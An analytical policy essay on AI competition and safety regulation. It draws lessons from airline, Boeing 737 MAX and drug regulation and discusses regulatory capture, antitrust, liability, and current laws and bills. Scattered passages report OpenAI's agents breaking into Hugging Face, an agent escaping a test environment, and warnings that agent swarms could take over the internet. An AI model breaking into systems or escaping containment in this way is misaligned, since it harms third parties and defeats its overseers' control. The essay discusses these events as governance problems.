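Airline safety seems to depend more on finances than on the number of competitors. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found more accidents at less profitable ones, especially among the smaller carriers. A profit margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal accidents the following year. *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) found that a 10% rise in fuel prices was followed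 three months later by 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents. Market concentration had no statistically significant effect at the 5% level, though the estimate pointed towards more accidents when competition was stronger. This evidence suggests that an AI company might be more tempted to neglect safety when it runs short of funding than when it gains another competitor.

Fear of losing customers probably wasn't enough to keep airlines safe. In the two weeks after a DC-10 crashed in Sioux City in 1989, a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a flight on that type of plane avoided it, but bookings were almost back to normal within eight weeks. After an earlier DC-10 crash, in 1979, the manufacturer's shares fell about 10% in four days, then another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Rose points out that investors may have feared action by the regulator as much as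 damage to the manufacturer's reputation.

The effect of the safety rules themselves is harder to measure, because every large American airline had to follow them. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on pilots, training and maintenance at small commuter airlines, and their rate of passenger deaths then fell by more than half. But the risk on large jets fell by about two-thirds over much the same period without a similar change in the rules.

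Competition also made some travellers safer, because lower fares led them to fly instead of drive, and flying is much less dangerous. One study estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thought this implausibly high, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save over 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. Cheap AI could similarly improve safety wherever it replaces something more dangerous, and a rule that delayed it would also delay that improvement.

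Airline safety rules were already in place when competition increased, whereas competition in AI is growing before governments have settled on safety rules. Airline regulators had also learned from decades of crashes, which are hard to hide and usually leave evidence of their cause. The airline record is therefore a good argument for combining competition with common safety rules, but a poor one for relying on competition alone.

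### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airline safety also depends on who checks that companies follow the rules. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarizes the five causes of the 737 MAX crashes listed by a congressional investigation: pressure on production, faulty assumptions about the design, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the people who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Production was under pressure because Boeing was in a hurry to match a rival plane, the Airbus A320neo. In its announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee also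 blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

The FAA had delegated part of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing employees, a common practice in the industry, so they were checking a plane that their employer needed to sell quickly. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

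The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is the work of one party. It also can't show what Boeing would have done without a rival. Airbus faced the same competition, and no similar design fault brought down the A320neo. Competition probably made shortcuts more attractive to Boeing, but its management and the FAA still had to allow them. Boeing and Airbus made nearly all the world's large airliners, and having so few competitors did not prevent the disaster.

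Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 737 MAX as a case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. That is only partly right, because Boeing also needed the government's approval, and it got that approval from a regulator that had delegated some of the certification work to Boeing itself. Government testing of AI models could have the same weakness. The problem may be worse in AI, where the developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models, so a regulator would be tempted to delegate even more. The regulator could still let companies run tests, as long as it had enough experts to repeat the important ones and managers who listened to those experts.

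### Medicines

Drug approval is the usual example of a rule that makes competitors prove their products are safe before selling them. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic that contained a poisonous solvent. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

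That law was in force when a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data, and the drug was still not on sale in America when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of babies in other countries but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. In 1962 Congress went further and required companies to show in controlled trials that a new drug worked.

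The tests changed what companies could sell. Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA checked drugs only for safety, and a later expert review found that about three in ten of the drugs that reached the market in those years didn't work as claimed. Before 1962, a company that paid for good trials could lose sales to one that didn't, but afterwards every company had to pay for them.

The 1962 law also reduced the number of new drugs and delayed those that were approved. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number fell by more than half after the law passed, and thought that patients had lost more than they gained. The law may not have caused the whole decline, because new drugs had already become rarer before it passed and became rarer in other countries too. Some of the drugs that never reached the market would also have been useless. But a patient who dies waiting for a good drug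 is much harder to notice than one who dies from a bad drug, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious.

Some of the delay in approving drugs came from a shortage of staff at the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. Congress also set targets for review times. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues later estimated that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. A government that required approval for AI models could avoid some of the delay by hiring enough reviewers at the start, although relying on fees from the companies might make the regulator too friendly to them.

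Drug trials work partly because the question is narrow. A company tests one unchanging chemical against one illness by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and its developer may replace it before a trial as long as a drug trial could finish. Trials are also bad at finding very rare harms. If a drug causes no serious harm in 3,000 patients, doctors can be fairly sure that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000, which may be acceptable for a serious illness. A 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster that killed millions would not be acceptable, and nobody could run a trial to measure it.

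Drug companies test a drug on small groups of volunteers first and expand the trials only if the results are good. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they gave Mythos Preview and Astra to selected organizations first, but they decided for themselves when to widen access. A drug company and its competitors all have to convince the regulator before they can do so.

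## Who should decide: government, companies and the charge of capture

Some people want the government rather than companies to decide how fast AI develops. They argue that only a government can bind unwilling companies, that it answers to the people a disaster would hurt, and that it isn't competing against the companies it would regulate.

### Is government a better judge?

The best of these reasons is that a government can bind unwilling firms. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, as Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A government could have required the labs to pause. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that Washington could already require American companies to slow down, with little setup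 time, although preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective.

A regulator that has power may not use it well. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious problems at the bank but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. A national government also has little power over foreign developers.

Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Elections are slow, however. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Americans elected a new Congress in November, and the Democrats won't take control of both houses until January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the change of control to affect the prospects for AI laws, though the White House may still resist. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents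 might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, which could be as early as March. People in other countries face the same danger but can't vote in American elections.

The weakest claim is that government has no stake in the AI race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin cites a forecast that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown that hurt the companies would hurt the whole economy.

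Still, the government's stake differs from a company's, because the country gains about as much whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, the two firms' combined payoff is 100 if both test, 80 if one rushes and 60 if both rush. A government that cared only about that total would make both firms test. One that also wanted to beat another country might still choose too fast a pace.

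### What insiders asked for

Employees of frontier AI labs published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a later version has 1,386 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the tools for a slowdown to be ready, but not for an immediate slowdown, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. People who disagreed about how close the danger was could therefore all sign, so the signatures don't measure support for slowing down now.

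Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. In added comments, some signatories disagreed about the government's role. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the plan would work only internationally and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

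On September 12, Amodei published a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, and give them nearly the same access as employees. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
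3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Holland & Knight explain that under the second step, for example, a model that became good enough at exploiting software flaws might have to pass certain alignment checks before its developer could continue. Companies could also limit how much computing power they use for training, or how much they use AI to improve AI.

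Amodei thought regulation would work better than a voluntary agreement because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". His rivals agreed with him about the pace but not about who should set it. Sam Altman also promised to admit evaluators, but said the next day that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He reportedly told employees that an industry standards body would have to form without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

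Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis linked the plan to his own proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models. Under Musk's idea, the testers would have the skill to do the work and a strong motive to find faults. But they would also have a motive to delay a competitor's product and would get an early look at it.

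At the end of November, Amodei made his request to legislators more specific. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the main provisions. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release. After a big advance in capability, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successors.

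### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In the best-known account of it, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and get rules that work mainly in their favour. A rule that costs each customer a few dollars may be worth millions to each of a handful of firms, so the firms lobby for it and the customers hardly notice. Stigler thought industries wanted governments to subsidise them, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes and help fix prices.

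Critics of the AI companies see signs of regulatory capture in the companies' proposals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. In 2026 Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' appeals for regulation to a "Trojan horse". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

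The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the fullest version of the charge. It argues that leading labs spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and that if they all slowed down together, each could spend less without fear of being overtaken. The article compares this to railways that had agreed on high prices and then lobbied for laws requiring them all to publish their rates. Those laws exposed any railway that secretly gave discounts. Evaluators in every AI lab could make it just as easy to catch a company that broke an agreement to slow down.

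This is a good point, and Fudenberg and Koh's model supports it, since the firms in the model hold back only because each can see what the other is doing. That openness can support a safety agreement or a cartel. But evaluators can report whether a company has tested its models properly while keeping its prices, customers and product plans from its competitors.

A fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on small companies. If compulsory tests cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $50 billion and half the revenue of one with sales of $100 million. In a post on X in August, Amodei answered that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leaders and help smaller rivals. He pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. His preferred version of pacing would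 limit only the most capable models, so everyone else could catch up.

That protects challengers while they are behind. But a challenger that caught up would meet the limit just when it might have overtaken the leaders, so the limit could still protect their lead. Exempting small firms also doesn't prove a scheme is harmless. In the 1930s, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed government-backed trade associations to keep prices high, and his plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees.

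A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, because rules based on features of the models, such as the computing power used to train them, may quickly go out of date. This would also spare small firms, but a small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model might escape the rules.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have more reason to worry. They can't monitor how people use a model or withdraw it after release, so a rule that required either would amount to a ban. Open models can also help with security. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used one called GLM to analyse the attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models interfered with the work, according to The American Conservative. Amodei wants open models tested as they approach the frontier. Testing would help Anthropic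 against some of its cheapest competitors, but a government worried about irreversible releases would want it too.

### Telling sincerity from self-interest

A company can want a rule that benefits it and still be sincere about safety. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule that binds both firms leaves both better off and also prevents the disaster. So showing that Anthropic would profit from regulation doesn't establish why the company wants it.

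Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators from the demands that would also bind its competitors. The promise is credible because it means giving up money and some control over the company. Such a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but refusing to act alone is very weak evidence of insincerity, because a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse too.

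The details of the rules a company asks for are more revealing.

| Question | A firm that wants less danger | A firm that wants protection | What Amodei has asked for or done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule hit hardest? | The most capable developers | New firms and open models | Limits on the leaders, with tests for open models near the frontier |
| Can people still sue a firm that obeyed the rule? | Yes | No | Yes, if the firm didn't take enough care |
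| Can states set stricter rules? | Yes, where useful | No | Yes, in many areas |
| Who can block a model? | An authority the firm doesn't control | A body the firms control | A public authority |
| What does the firm do without a law? | Something costly, but less than it wants from everyone | Only what is cheap or already planned | A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and a trial of a 14-day wait |

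InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) includes the answers on lawsuits and state laws. Anthropic's 14-day trial is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants a law to require. One would expect this gap from a company that fears falling behind competitors by acting alone, but a company that wanted good publicity might also choose a short wait.

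On this evidence, Anthropic doesn't look like a company that only wants protection. But essays are easy to write, and the wording a company's lobbyists seek when Congress drafts a law would be better evidence. It would also help to know whether a company still supported a limit after falling behind, when the limit might stop it from catching up.

Motives can also be mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, because Amodei has not delayed the company's plans to sell shares to the public. Companies can support good or bad rules whatever their motives, so legislators should judge a proposal mainly by whom it binds, who enforces it and whether it reduces the danger.

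### May companies agree to slow down?

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead explains that the legal risk of a pause would depend on how companies arranged it:

- If each company decides for itself to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
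- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests their models and tells them when to pause, they have a better defence than with a direct agreement. But one company's failed test could still stop another's work.
- If the companies agree directly with each other to pause, the risk is highest.

The promises, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also be evidence in court that the companies had an agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. A court might treat AI differently because a disaster would hurt many people outside the industry, but a company that lost could have to pay three times the damages.

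Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't need one. These positions conflict less than they seem to. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, the talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing down. Several antitrust experts noted that US authorities have already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Critics of the waiver are therefore probably right that companies can warn each other about many dangers without one. But an agreement on how fast to develop new models is much harder to defend under existing law.

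Others consider a waiver dangerous. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under its protection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse. Companies that met to discuss their pace of development could easily discuss prices or divide up customers as well.

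A narrow exemption could reduce that danger. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that Congress allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are subject to outside review. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff covers only sharing information about threats, so it wouldn't permit an agreement to slow down.

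The antitrust authorities could also help without a new law. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Ferguson, then a commissioner at the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. New guidelines could explain which kinds of joint safety work are lawful. A company can ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before going ahead, but that is more work than consulting guidelines.

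If Congress required companies to stop at certain levels of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other. Critics who fear a cartel therefore have a reason to prefer direct regulation to an antitrust waiver. Companies could still lobby the regulator, but they wouldn't have to negotiate the pace of development with each other in private.

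### Liability, insurance and private regulators

Some critics would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause. Il Foglio asks whether the world needs an agreement on the pace of technology to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment. It recommends certified containment, rapid reporting of incidents and full liability for negligent releases. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who thinks the commission could do more to hold companies liable for harm from their products.

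One advantage of liability is that nobody in government has to know the best precautions beforehand. It suits accidents like the July break-in, where the victim knew who was responsible and OpenAI could easily afford to pay for the damage. In a negligence case, though, the victim has to show that the company took less than reasonable care, which is harder if every company in a race has low standards. Liability also doesn't remove the advantage of being first, as the market models showed.

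Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for some of the risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer would inspect a developer, charge more for dangerous practices and perhaps refuse cover, which would give the developer a reason to be careful. But insurers limit what they will pay. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $3 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, so the premium reflects about one three-hundredth of the expected damage. Insurers also have very few past AI disasters to estimate the risk from.

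The US government extends insurance for nuclear power by requiring each plant to buy private cover and making all operators share the cost of any accident that exceeds that cover. This gives operators a financial reason to care about each other's safety. A similar pool could make AI companies less tolerant of a careless rival. But the nuclear scheme covers about $16 billion, while Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

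Governments could also license private regulators. Amodei would allow licensed third parties to do the compulsory testing. He also supports Hassabis's standards body, which he compares to FINRA, a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Private regulators can often hire faster and pay more than governments.

Karpf doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators would either earn similar salaries from people invested in the industry, or earn much less and eventually apply to work for the company they were checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. The American Conservative adds that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting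 firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That much money gives Accenture a good reason not to upset Anthropic.

The record of New York's garages suggests that a government should assign the evaluators. It could also pay them from a levy on all developers and make them wait before taking a job at a company they had checked. Bova and colleagues' proposal to pay private regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour would help too. Government inspectors would also be tempted by jobs in the industry, and their salaries are usually lower. Private regulation still needs a capable public authority to license the evaluators and stop a model that fails.

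### What experts and the public think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous reasons and could change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as a race between AI developers or "state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

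The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest. If organizations and governments added no new precautions, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. With practical precautions, they rated five risks above 10%, and competitive dynamics was no longer among them. They apparently considered it more manageable than some other risks, such as dangerous capabilities. Because the definition of competitive dynamics includes states, the figures don't show how much of the danger the experts attributed to companies.

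Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts who was most able to address each risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. This supports giving people outside the companies a say, but the experts weren't choosing between regulation and self-restraint by companies.

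Most Americans favour regulation in polls, though the best-known polls predate the incidents of 2026. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question combined safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking mainly about their privacy.

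In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Not going far enough worried 58% of them more, and going too far worried 21% more. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

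## What governments have enacted, and whether it slows the race

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that limits how fast companies may develop AI. The laws in force mainly require companies to explain and manage their risks. Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, including one that would let regulators limit the growth of AI capabilities, but Congress has passed none of them.

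### Disclosure, approval and limits on growth

Suppose a company can build a model in six months and needs three more to test it properly. Under a disclosure rule, it can skip the tests, publish a report admitting this, and release the model three months before a careful rival. Customers may object, but the head start is worth as much to the company as it was without the rule.

If a regulator must approve a model before it can be sold, a company gains nothing by skipping the required tests. It can still get ahead by building the model in four months instead of six. A limit on the growth of capabilities removes that advantage too, since a company that reaches the limit early has to wait.

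Only approval and limits on growth therefore directly affect the race. Disclosure can help indirectly, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model find it harder to keep to a slower pace when progress is hidden. But none of the laws in the table requires companies to show each other their unreleased models.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Before release | Penalty | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
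| EU AI Act | Law | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Tests and risk reduction for the most capable models | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | A published safety report | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | None |
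| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits, not tied to a release | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Risk plans and outside review | Civil or criminal penalties | Emergency suspension only |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers of advanced models | Government approval | No release without approval | None |
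| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Frontier developers | Government tests and standards | Blocked release, and liability for harm to others | Regulators could set one |

### The laws in force

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

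The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't need approval before release, though the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The evaluator METR (2025) combined the code's safety chapter with the common elements of companies' existing safety policies to write a sample safety framework for developers. The two sources fit together easily, which suggests that the code includes much of what careful companies were already doing.

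California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may act too late, so the law makes companies produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions, and the state can check their claims.

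The checks have gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the state laws generally count an incident as critical only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it isn't clear that a company would have to report a similar break-in. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

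SB 53 also lets a company loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The fine of up to $1 million is small for a company with annual sales of $50 billion, which takes in that much about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, which is more likely to outweigh the gain from a rushed release.

New York weakened its RAISE Act before enacting it. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The governor signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to changes that removed the ban and brought it closer to California's law. California's governor had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, and Illinois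 has since passed a similar law.

Even disclosure requirements can meet resistance. A Utah bill that required public safety plans cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026 but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The standards for that review were still confidential in September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

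The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia promised four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no legal duties.

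On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have the board committees review compliance by then.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore look for an auditor that suits it, much as New York drivers looked for lenient garages. In Gan's model, the Accord leaves the race as fast as before because it sets no limit on speed.

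Outside checks may also turn out weaker than companies promised. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

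The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is mostly a disclosure bill. Developers would publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by licensed private organizations. The original version would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan has since proposed a revision that adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't signed on to the revision, which still contains no binding federal safety standards.

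Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private organizations would test the models, and companies could still race to get theirs ready for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, addresses the race directly. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release, so they might catch a dangerous model before it escaped from a lab. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or what companies put into development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties by acting in unintended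 ways.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Such a ban would limit how capable AI could become but not how fast companies could develop it, so they could still race each other up to that limit.

### What Anthropic asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing of AI models. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Developers would test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the results, and the government could block a dangerous release. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

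Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure. In an essay with the same title, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now wanted testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's. This went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

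In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said it represented the June proposals. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to block a model. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would owe the department no deference and would have to consider the harm its order might do to the developer, users and the public, but the bill has no instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model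 on sale. Officials could seldom prove before release that a disaster was imminent, so they would probably use this power very rarely.

Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. A lenient evaluator could still expect more business. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws without a federal law at least as strong as its own framework.

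Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Amodei's November principles, which call for a federal minimum that states can exceed, are much closer to the June proposal. The October draft is still useful evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were seeking, though they may have asked for what they thought could pass.

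### How to measure pace

A regulator can't limit the growth of capabilities without some way to measure it. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

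To calculate it, testers give the model a passage and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next. For *N* words,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is 4, meaning it is about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better predictions lower the number, so a limit on capability would ban models with a perplexity below a certain level. The test takes few resources to run, and the result usually improves smoothly as developers train models with more computing power.

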